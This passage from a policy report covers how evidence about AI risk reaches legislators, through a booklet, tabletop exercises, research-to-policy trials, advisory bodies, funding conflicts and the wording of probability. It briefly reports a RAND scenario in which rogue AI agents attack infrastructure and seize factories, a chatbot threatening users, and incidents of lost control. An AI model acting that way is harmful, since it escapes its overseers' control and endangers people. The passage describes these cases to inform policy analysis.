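That disagreement appears near the start of *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a booklet that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, produced for US policymakers in May 2026. The booklet is eight pages long, including notes, and accompanies a longer report that FAS wrote with the Future of Life Institute. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, who wrote the booklet, begin with three views of AI. Some people think the technology is overhyped and will stay limited. Others think it could become far more capable than humans and escape their control. A third group considers it powerful but normal, and expects companies, armies and governments to adapt to it over decades.

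The booklet then divides any risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, a scheme that security analysts often use. In a cyberattack, the threat is attackers, who can work faster and with less skill if AI helps them. The vulnerability is employees who fall for fake messages and computer systems with weak points. The consequence might be a power cut that spreads from one network to another. The scheme is useful because each part suggests different remedies. A government could limit access to the most dangerous models, repair the weak systems, or prepare hospitals to work without power.

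Reddie, Stephenson and Lim use the same example to show how the three views lead to different policies. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped would consider the worry about cyberattacks exaggerated. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology would expect better defences to spread over the next couple of decades. Someone who expects superintelligence might want radical new regulation soon.

For legislators, the most useful part may be a list of five questions to ask anybody who proposes a policy. In shortened form, they are:

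- Who is the main actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
- What evidence are you relying on?
- Are you mainly worried about accidents, misuse or loss of control?
- What evidence would change your mind?
- Will that evidence arrive before it is too late to act?

A legislator could put these questions to both a campaigner and a company lobbyist and compare their answers. This requires no technical knowledge and should help show whether the two disagree about facts or about something else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its sceptics and worried experts something close to the fourth question, and they found it hard to answer well even after weeks of work, so a lobbyist may struggle with it in a hearing.

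The recommendations cover testing, early warning of new capabilities, stricter rules for the most capable models, care in how organisations use AI, stronger defences and better preparation for failures. All of them depend on the government hiring more people who understand the technology. FAS presents the list as suitable for all three views of AI's future, but this is truer of some items than others. Better protection for power stations makes sense whether or not AI becomes superintelligent, but someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would see little reason for special rules on advanced models.

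The booklet is much easier to finish than the International AI Safety Report, but it covers fewer subjects. It concentrates on security and leaves out discrimination, privacy and job losses. It also doesn't estimate how likely any of its risks are.

It gives no information about how many offices received it. Researchers could look for evidence of use by searching transcripts of congressional hearings for versions of the five questions and comparing how often members asked them before and after May 2026. A rise would not prove that members had read the booklet, because some of the questions are fairly obvious, but a closer match in wording would be more convincing.

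### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Officials can also learn about a risk through a tabletop exercise, in which participants receive news of an invented crisis and discuss what they would do. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run several on AI.

One of its scenarios begins with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants play senior members of the National Security Council and must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories around the world. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

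*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of this scenario in 2025. The participants disagreed most about who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to shut down infected networks quickly if it was rogue AI. They could hardly do both at once, so many wanted the government to get better at tracing AI attacks. They also looked for steps that would help in either case, such as protecting military communications.

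People can agree that a situation is extremely serious and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about one fact. Policymakers could learn from a briefing that the fact will matter, but the briefing can't settle what the answer is.

The exercises provide less evidence about officials than one might expect, because only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 took part in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Smith and colleagues based their findings on note-takers' records because they wanted to learn what the United States would need in such a crisis. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from measuring whether two hours of role-play changed anyone's priorities.

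*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series that involved more officials. Sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France each had 15 to 20 senior policymakers playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had helped to fund, for large-scale cyberattacks. While the ministers were working out how to pressure its developer, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so there was no company they could order to withdraw it.

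The team built the scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Stephen Clare, who helped write that report, also worked on the exercises. About 50 senior officials had to make decisions based on the report's findings, which is a much more active use of it than receiving a copy. But the organisers chose the source, so the exercises don't show that officials would have turned to the report themselves.

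Participants spent part of the session debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem. Afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes an emergency. They also wanted their own experts to assess AI models, because in the exercise they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. RAND's summary includes these shared conclusions but not how the officials ranked AI risks beforehand.

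*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on an exercise in which members of the US House considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

Nobody seems to have published before-and-after results for officials who took part in an exercise on AI risk. The problem extends beyond AI. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a literature review, found only three papers that dealt with assessing the participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, and two of those did so through a discussion with participants afterwards. Participants who enjoyed an exercise may rate it highly without having learned much.

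Even if an exercise clearly changed officials' views, the change would need careful interpretation, because the exercise assumes that the crisis has already happened. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely, although nobody had learned anything new. Officials who act out a rogue AI attack might likewise come to think one more likely. They would have better grounds for believing that their government has no plan for such an attack, because they would have looked for one during the exercise.

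### A trial of a briefing's effect on priorities

A trial in US state legislatures could supply the comparison group that ControlAI's meetings and the September 2026 Senate briefing lacked.

A nonpartisan research office would invite legislators to a 45-minute briefing on either AI risk or drought. Those who accepted would fill in a private survey and then be randomly assigned to one of the two briefings. Both groups would have accepted the same invitation and had an equally friendly meeting with an expert, so neither factor could explain a difference in their views on AI. The study would use a nonpartisan office because Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates.

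The survey would need to make legislators choose between subjects. After the Harvard talk on AI and human extinction, 96 per cent of the people Kestin and Soares surveyed agreed at least somewhat that AI risk should be a global priority. A question that nearly everyone answers with yes can't show much change, and people can agree without giving anything up. Instead, legislators could divide 100 points among ten subjects, including AI, drought, housing and hospitals. Any points they added to AI would have to come from another subject, just as any time they spend on AI has to come from other work. In a second question, they would divide 100 points among several AI risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud, job losses, discrimination and loss of control.

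The researchers would ask the same questions a week later and again after six months. They should look at how far apart the legislators' answers are as well as the average. For example, if four legislators give AI 5, 5, 10 and 10 points before the briefing and 5, 5, 30 and 30 after it, the average rises from 7.5 to 17.5, but the gap between the two pairs also grows from 5 points to 25. The briefing has made AI a higher priority on average while making the legislators disagree more about it.

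Such a trial could be fairly small. If legislators' answers have a standard deviation of 10 points (most fall within 10 points of the average) and the researchers want to detect a rise of 3 points, the usual rule of thumb gives about 16 × (10 ÷ 3)², or 178 people per group. If first answers predict later ones well (a correlation of 0.7), adjusting for them cuts this to about 90 per group. Allowing for a third of participants to drop out, the office would have to recruit about 270 legislators in total. García Martínez gave about eight introductory briefings a month, so at her pace four people could do the work in nine months.

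The researchers could measure how much legislators pass on to colleagues in the drought group by varying the share of participants who hear about AI, from a tenth in some chambers to half in others. If members of the drought group became more interested in AI in chambers where more of their colleagues had heard about it, the information was probably spreading. This design would need more legislators and many of the country's 99 state legislative chambers.

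A third group could receive the AI briefing followed by a request to sign a public statement, as in ControlAI's meetings. Signing might strengthen legislators' commitment, or the request might make some of them suspicious of everything they had just heard. The researchers would also want to track what all the groups did over the next year, such as the bills they sponsored and the questions they asked in hearings, because answers on a private survey don't commit legislators to act.

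## Does working with experts help more than reading their papers?

After a single briefing, legislators have to find their own answers to any later questions. Some researchers have tried staying in contact, so that an office can ask for evidence while drafting a bill. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of this approach in the US Congress, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. The trial involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and focused on policy for children and families.

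### The trial in Congress

A member of the programme's staff first meets with a congressional office to ask about its plans and what it needs to know. The staff then search a network of volunteer researchers, whom they have trained in how Congress works and how to avoid lobbying. Those who know the subject send quick answers, and the staff arrange for some of them to meet the office. An aide working on a bill about opioid addiction, for example, might ask for a fact sheet, a witness for a hearing or comments on the bill's wording. Ideally, the office keeps consulting the same researchers as new questions come up.

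Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials but none of this help, so the trial comes close to comparing experts with papers. Over the next six months, the two groups introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained research language, such as a reference to a scientific study. The programme had no clear effect on whether an office introduced a bill on children and families, but 23.3 per cent more offices in the programme introduced one with research language, and 20.8 per cent fewer introduced one without it. The groups had been similar in the six months before the trial.

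These figures could be percentage points or relative differences. The published percentages fit a total of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced at least one bill with research language. If the groups were equal in size, a gap of 23.3 percentage points would mean roughly 35 such offices in the programme and 25 in the control group, while a relative difference would mean about 33 and 27. In their article for Issues in Science and Technology, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott call the result statistically significant, which fits the larger gap better. Even with that gap, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 42 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

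Staff in the programme also rated research about 7 per cent more highly as a way of understanding issues (p = 0.04, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance). Weiss thought this conceptual use of research was the most common. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they valued research for developing a particular policy or for defending a position. Staff in the programme knew that researchers had just been helping them, which may have made some of their answers more generous.

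"Research language" is a loose measure. A bill that only called for a study could count, and the coding did not show whether a bill described the evidence accurately. Issues in Science and Technology reports that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law, but the citations may not be the reason. A sponsor who works hard on a bill may both look up the research and win the votes to pass it.

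The researchers who developed the programme also ran the trial, and the offices had agreed to meet them. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) cites an independent ethnography in which participating offices found the researchers' answers helpful and planned to stay in touch. This is evidence that the offices liked the service, but not that it improved their bills.

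The service is fairly cheap. Scott and colleagues put its cost at about $1,600 per office, so covering all 535 members of Congress would cost around $860,000. It relies on volunteer researchers, about 30 of whom spent some 288 hours answering requests in the pilot. The team later tried online badges and reminders of the benefits of taking part, but neither made researchers contribute more.

An AI version might have more trouble finding neutral volunteers than one on child abuse, because so many AI experts work for companies that a new law would regulate.

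### Why a knowledge broker didn't clearly win

*A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) compared a knowledge broker with two cheaper ways of getting research to Canadian public health departments. The trial randomly assigned 108 of the country's 141 departments to three groups of 36. The research came from seven systematic reviews on promoting healthy body weight in children.

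One group had access to a website with the reviews and short summaries. In a second group, the person in charge of these programmes also received seven weekly emails, each linking to one review. The third group had the website, the emails and a broker. The broker contacted each department at least once a month, offered to visit for a day or two, ran workshops and helped staff apply the research to local plans. Dobbins and colleagues expected the broker to have the most effect.

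They asked each department which of 11 well-supported practices it had adopted, such as pressing schools for more physical education. The averages below are calculated from their published estimates.

| Group | Practices before | Practices after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Website and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 | +1.4 |
| Website, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.5 |

The email group gained 1.67 more practices than the website group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97). Some of this may have been catching up, since the email group started one practice behind and finished only about 0.7 ahead. The estimate for the broker group was −0.19, with an interval from −1.50 to 1.12, so the broker could have helped or harmed slightly. Departments' ratings of how far research had informed a recent decision rose in all three groups, with no clear difference between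 them.

Oddly, the broker group did worse than the email group, even though it received the same emails. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's other activities may have diluted a simple message. The broker also taught staff to frame questions and judge evidence, which could have delayed decisions until after the one-year programme ended.

One full-time broker served 30 English-speaking departments, an average of less than eight working days each over the year. About 30 per cent of departments took little or no part, and in many others only one person worked with the broker. In 30 per cent of the departments that finished the study, a different person answered the second survey, so some of the apparent changes may only reflect differences in what the two respondents knew.

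The broker may have suited some departments better than others. The broker group improved most where staff said their department placed a relatively low value on research, but got worse where they said it placed a high value on research. In those departments, the email group improved most. Perhaps people who already wanted research only needed someone to find it for them, while the others needed help to use it. This is plausible, but the pattern comes from splitting three small groups into even smaller ones. Of the five randomised trials in a later review, *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, this was the only one with a significant difference in practice between groups.

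The two trials do not necessarily contradict each other. The congressional offices said what they wanted to know, whereas the Canadian researchers chose the subject in advance. Adding a sentence about research to a bill is also easier than starting a health programme, which needs staff and money. And the trial in Congress had no group that received only well-chosen emails, so emails alone might have worked just as well.

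### Permanent sources of advice on AI

Neither trial dealt with AI. Several kinds of organisation offer legislators and officials ongoing advice on AI, but the evidence on these organisations is mostly much weaker than a randomised trial.

| Source | Whom it serves | Who pays | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative technology offices | Committees and members | The legislature | Case histories and counts of reports |
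| Placed fellows | The office or agency that hosts them | Foundations, individuals and sometimes companies | Mainly the fellows' later careers |
| Government AI institutes | Ministers and agencies | Taxpayers | Published tests of AI models, which don't show their influence on decisions |
| EU scientific panel | The EU's AI Office and national regulators | The European Commission | Too early to judge |

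The best-known legislative office was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. According to Transformer, committee leaders requested the reports, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in a 1996 book that the office stayed neutral because it had to serve committees with opposing views. Congress still closed it in 1995, when Republicans wanted to shrink the government. It then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

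Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. That is fast enough to be useful, but the publication date doesn't show whether legislators used the study.

Fellowship programmes place specialists in a legislator's office or a government agency, usually for a year or two. TechCongress, one of the oldest technology fellowships, had sent nearly 100 people to Congress by late 2023. Its founder, Travis Moore, said in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) that two-thirds wanted to stay but just under a third could, so Congress keeps losing people who have just learned how it works. Every fellow who had completed the Horizon Institute for Public Service's programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's donor advice page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.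 These figures show that fellowships can launch careers, but they don't measure whether the host offices made better decisions. If more offices wanted fellows than a programme could supply, it could choose the offices by lottery and, a year later, compare the work of those that got a fellow with the work of those that didn't.

Government AI institutes can run tests that few legislators could commission. Britain's AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual limits on civil service pay, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff. But it belongs to the executive, so parliamentarians mostly see what it chooses to publish. In its early years it also relied on companies to volunteer access to new models. A study of its influence would have to establish whether a test result changed a minister's decision or delayed a model's release, but governments and companies tend to keep such discussions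 private.

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has more formal power than most advisers. The European Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of them can formally alert the AI Office that an AI model may pose a serious risk. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or test the model. A third of the members can back a request for information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse it. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people lost control of AI models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, so its advice isn't fully independent of the two international reports.

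### Who pays the advisers?

Companies are by far the largest presence around Congress. In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying the federal government on AI at least once, nearly seven for each member of Congress. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. The count comes from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter AI rules. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce used the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

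Far fewer than 3,570 of these people are AI specialists, because most also lobby on other subjects and some mentioned only data centres or self-driving vehicles. But the count misses anyone who described their work only in general terms, such as "energy infrastructure".

Industry groups also pay for congressional aides to visit AI companies. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that a tech industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Another group, which includes lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, paid for trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers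 Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026). Aides can learn a lot on these visits, but they are unlikely to hear the best case for the state laws.

Company money has also helped pay for staff inside Congress. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, and Bordelon reported that about 35 per cent of the funding came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested the programme and helped raise the money. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

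AAAS replied that the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where they worked, and four of the companies also said they had no part in either decision. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and that anyone who wants good policy should talk to the people doing the work. A spokesperson for Senator Sherrod Brown, whose committee had one of the fellows, said Brown would always stand up to industry.

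Donors worried about AI risk have paid for fellows too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife run both funders. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised a Politico investigation that found more than a dozen fellows with Open Philanthropy funding in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had one. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI.

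Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does not promote particular policies, and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had publicly criticised warnings of an AI apocalypse. One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Many effective altruists, members of a movement to do the most good with their money and time, support limits on chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks, so Banks might have introduced the bill anyway.

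Academics who advise Congress may also have industry ties. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes a private discussion of AI that Representative Ro Khanna held with academics in February 2024. Many of the academics had links to technology companies. One was Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, which receives support from Google and Microsoft. Most of the people Tech Transparency Project named did not respond to its request for comment.

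By September 2026 these arguments had spread well beyond congressional offices. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration accused effective altruists of promoting AI "doom", while critics of that accusation called it a distraction from the public's growing concern. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Critics have thus accused people worried about AI risk both of shielding AI companies from regulation and of scaring the public about those companies' products. A legislator has good reason to ask who funded a warning, but the answer won't show whether the warning is right.

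### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

Disclosure lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Sludge's reporters found some of the trips by reading the travel forms that aides must file. Members of the EU panel must publish a declaration of interests that also covers relevant circumstances of close family. But the original source of money can be hard to trace. Horizon has received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on donations from wealthy individuals. Horizon then gave $150,000 from its general funds to the AAAS fellowship.

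People also don't always know what to do with a disclosure. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. A senator who knows that Nvidia funded a fellow has no formula for how far to discount the fellow's advice on chip exports.

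Panels can try to balance their members' interests and backgrounds. The EU panel includes no more than three people from any country, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or closely associated countries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees can join, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Excluding them would reduce the panel's expertise, as it would at the UN.

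Deciding which differences to balance is also hard. Horizon places its fellows fairly evenly with Republicans and Democrats, but that doesn't show whether the fellows hold a wide range of views on AI. If a panel instead had equal numbers of people who feared an AI catastrophe and people who dismissed the idea, readers might wrongly assume that experts were evenly split.

Under the EU's rules, the AI Office must help manage the panel's conflicts of interest and can dismiss members who break the independence rules. Somebody has to enforce these rules, but this creates a different difficulty, because a panel may find it awkward to criticise an office that can dismiss its members.

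Advisers can also keep advice separate from advocacy. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration trains its researchers to answer questions without supporting or opposing particular bills, whereas ControlAI asks for a signature at the end of a briefing. Legislators may find it easier to trust someone who isn't asking them for anything. But advisers can still favour a policy through the facts they choose, even unintentionally. And if they only answer questions, they may never mention a risk legislators haven't thought to ask about. They could set aside part of each meeting for new risks, but they would then have to decide which ones to discuss.

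Expert advice is hardest to keep separate from advocacy when the experts are fellows, because the offices they work for exist partly to advocate. A fellow who helps a senator write and defend an AI bill is doing advocacy, even if the organisation that placed the fellow takes no position. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asked the publication Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire the experts itself. Hiring them directly would remove the outside donor, but a senator's own employee would still have reason to look for evidence that supports the senator's position.

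## How should a briefing state uncertainty and disagreement?

Sooner or later, a legislator will ask how sure an adviser is. On AI risk, advisers often can't be very sure, but legislators still have to decide whether to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio's team, calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

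The dilemma arises because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. If the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, agents will be able to handle tasks about 11 times as long by the end of a two-year study as they could at the start. The study's findings might then describe systems that few people still use.

Waiting doesn't guarantee good evidence either, because pre-release tests often fail to predict what happens afterwards. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

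In 2025, several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that these would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models would, but they added extra safeguards before releasing them. A briefing that called those models either dangerous or safe would have misreported the tests.

### How much evidence should a law need?

Hardly anyone openly opposes evidence-based policy, but people disagree about what it requires. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

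In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that setting the standard of evidence too high can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Some lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents could be used against them in a lawsuit. If few harms are on record, that may be partly because nobody was required to record them.

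Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce more evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, they counted nine fully in place in the EU in February 2025 and one in Britain, its AI institute.

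They consider the cost of registering a model practically negligible. It is harder to believe that independent risk assessments, also on their list, would cost so little, because these need skilled assessors and access to unreleased models.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history shows that companies can abuse the demand for evidence, but it is weaker support for acting on the risk of AI catastrophes, because doctors had already measured the harm from smoking and there is no past AI catastrophe to measure.

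The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 19 others argued for evidence-based AI policy in 2025. In an earlier version, 17 authors had said that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised that version as vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. The 2025 article lists such ties and makes more specific proposals. Bommasani's group wants governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action.

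The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that policymakers support more transparency and reporting systems that generate evidence. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, includes such rules, among them a duty to report serious incidents. The two groups still disagree mainly about stronger measures. Bommasani's group puts more weight on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

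Others object to basing policy on forecasts at all. Arvind Narayanan (one of Bommasani's co-authors) and Sayash Kapoor have written that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. People also ask for more evidence of familiar harms such as discrimination. Casper and colleagues also quote Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, who saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

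A briefer can say what kind of decision the evidence would support, even though they can't settle this dispute. For example, a test result too weak to justify banning a model might still justify requiring its developer to run more tests.

### What readers think "very likely" means

Calibrated language is a set of fixed words for likelihood or confidence, each tied to a stated range or standard. The best-known example comes from the IPCC, the climate science panel. Its seven likelihood terms run from "virtually certain" (a probability above 99 per cent) to "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 per cent). The middle term, "about as likely as not", covers 33 to 66 per cent.

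The IPCC also separately rates its confidence in each finding, according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This would be useful for AI because an expert panel might have low confidence in every estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, which is different from thinking that the chance is low.

Readers interpret words like "likely" differently when a briefing doesn't tie them to a scale of probabilities. One person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50 per cent chance and another at least 75 per cent, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Publishing a scale helps less than one might hope.

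Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the scientists had in mind and its lowest and highest possible values. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, the IPCC's own range for one group and a narrower range for the other.

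| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, and a quarter of participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent. The table of official ranges helped only a little. Among people who could open it, 6 per cent gave a range for "very likely" that fitted the official one, compared with 3 per cent of those without it. Putting numbers in the sentence cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. Readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges, so briefers can use them to convey more precise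 evidence.

A much larger experiment in 2014, summarised in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), confirmed the pattern. It collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Researchers randomly assigned people to see either the IPCC's sentences with a separate table, or the same sentences with numbers beside each phrase. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended. Putting numbers in the sentences reduced this error and made the phrases' meanings more similar across languages. That matters for international reports, since *Lost in translation? Cross-cultural interpretations of the probability phrases* found that Chinese readers departed from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers did. But even with numbers, fewer than half of the estimates for the best-understood phrase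 in the 2014 experiment matched the guidelines.

The scales could be part of the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new scales from how Americans said they used phrases such as "likely", and tested them against British and Australian answers. Between 41 and 50 per cent of estimates fitted the new scales, compared with 25 to 27 per cent for the IPCC's. Part of the gain comes from wider ranges for the extreme phrases. One of the new scales starts "very likely" at 75 per cent instead of 90, so more answers fit but the phrase is less precise. It also starts "likely" at 40 per cent, so a scientist could call something likely when it would probably not happen.

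Organisations also choose different cut-offs. The figures below come from Ho and colleagues and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, and some organisations may have changed their scales since.

| Organisation | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Over 66% | Over 90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | Over 90% |
| US National Intelligence Council | 55–80% | 80–95% |
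| UK Defence Intelligence | 55–70% | 75–85% |

An attack with an 83 per cent chance of happening would be "likely" in a NATO report but "very likely" in a report from the United States or Britain, which both belong to NATO. The British scale of probability terms has no word for a 72 per cent chance.

Verma, Howgego and Padma reported how two IPCC authors reacted to the 2014 experiment. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider the results carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and none had seriously objected. But people who misread "very likely" usually assume that everyone else reads it the same way, so they would have no reason to object.

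Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. Delegates who negotiate climate reports for a living may do better, but professionals need help too. When Ho and colleagues repeated their work with Canadian and British intelligence analysts, scales based on how people use the words again worked better than the official ones. In another experiment, 1,202 people recruited online read an invented intelligence assessment. Their interpretations matched NATO's scale better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone (*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*). EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that researchers consistently criticise the use of words alone. None of these experiments tested whether readers then made better decisions.

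### How the AI report marks doubt and disagreement

The introduction to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no table showing what probabilities words such as "likely" stand for. The executive summary predicts that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and readers have to guess whether "likely" means 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

The report is better at showing what isn't known. Its chapters on individual risks list gaps in the evidence, and the writers warn that including a risk does not mean they consider it likely. They describe four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from a standstill to systems that match people at most mental work, and call all four plausible without giving probabilities. A minister could use the scenarios to check whether a plan would work in each one, but not to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

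The report mostly describes disagreement with phrases such as "some experts" and "others". On loss of control, for example, some experts think human extinction is plausible and others think it is implausible. The report explains what the two sides disagree about, but not how many people are on each side, so "some" could mean half the field or a handful of people. When a good survey exists, like the one of national security specialists described earlier, a briefing could tell legislators much more by giving the middle estimate, the spread, and who answered.

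Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement. In the eight-week project that brought sceptics and worried experts together, the midpoint between the two groups' final forecasts of an existential catastrophe was about 10 per cent, which is half the worried group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'.

### One finding in three versions

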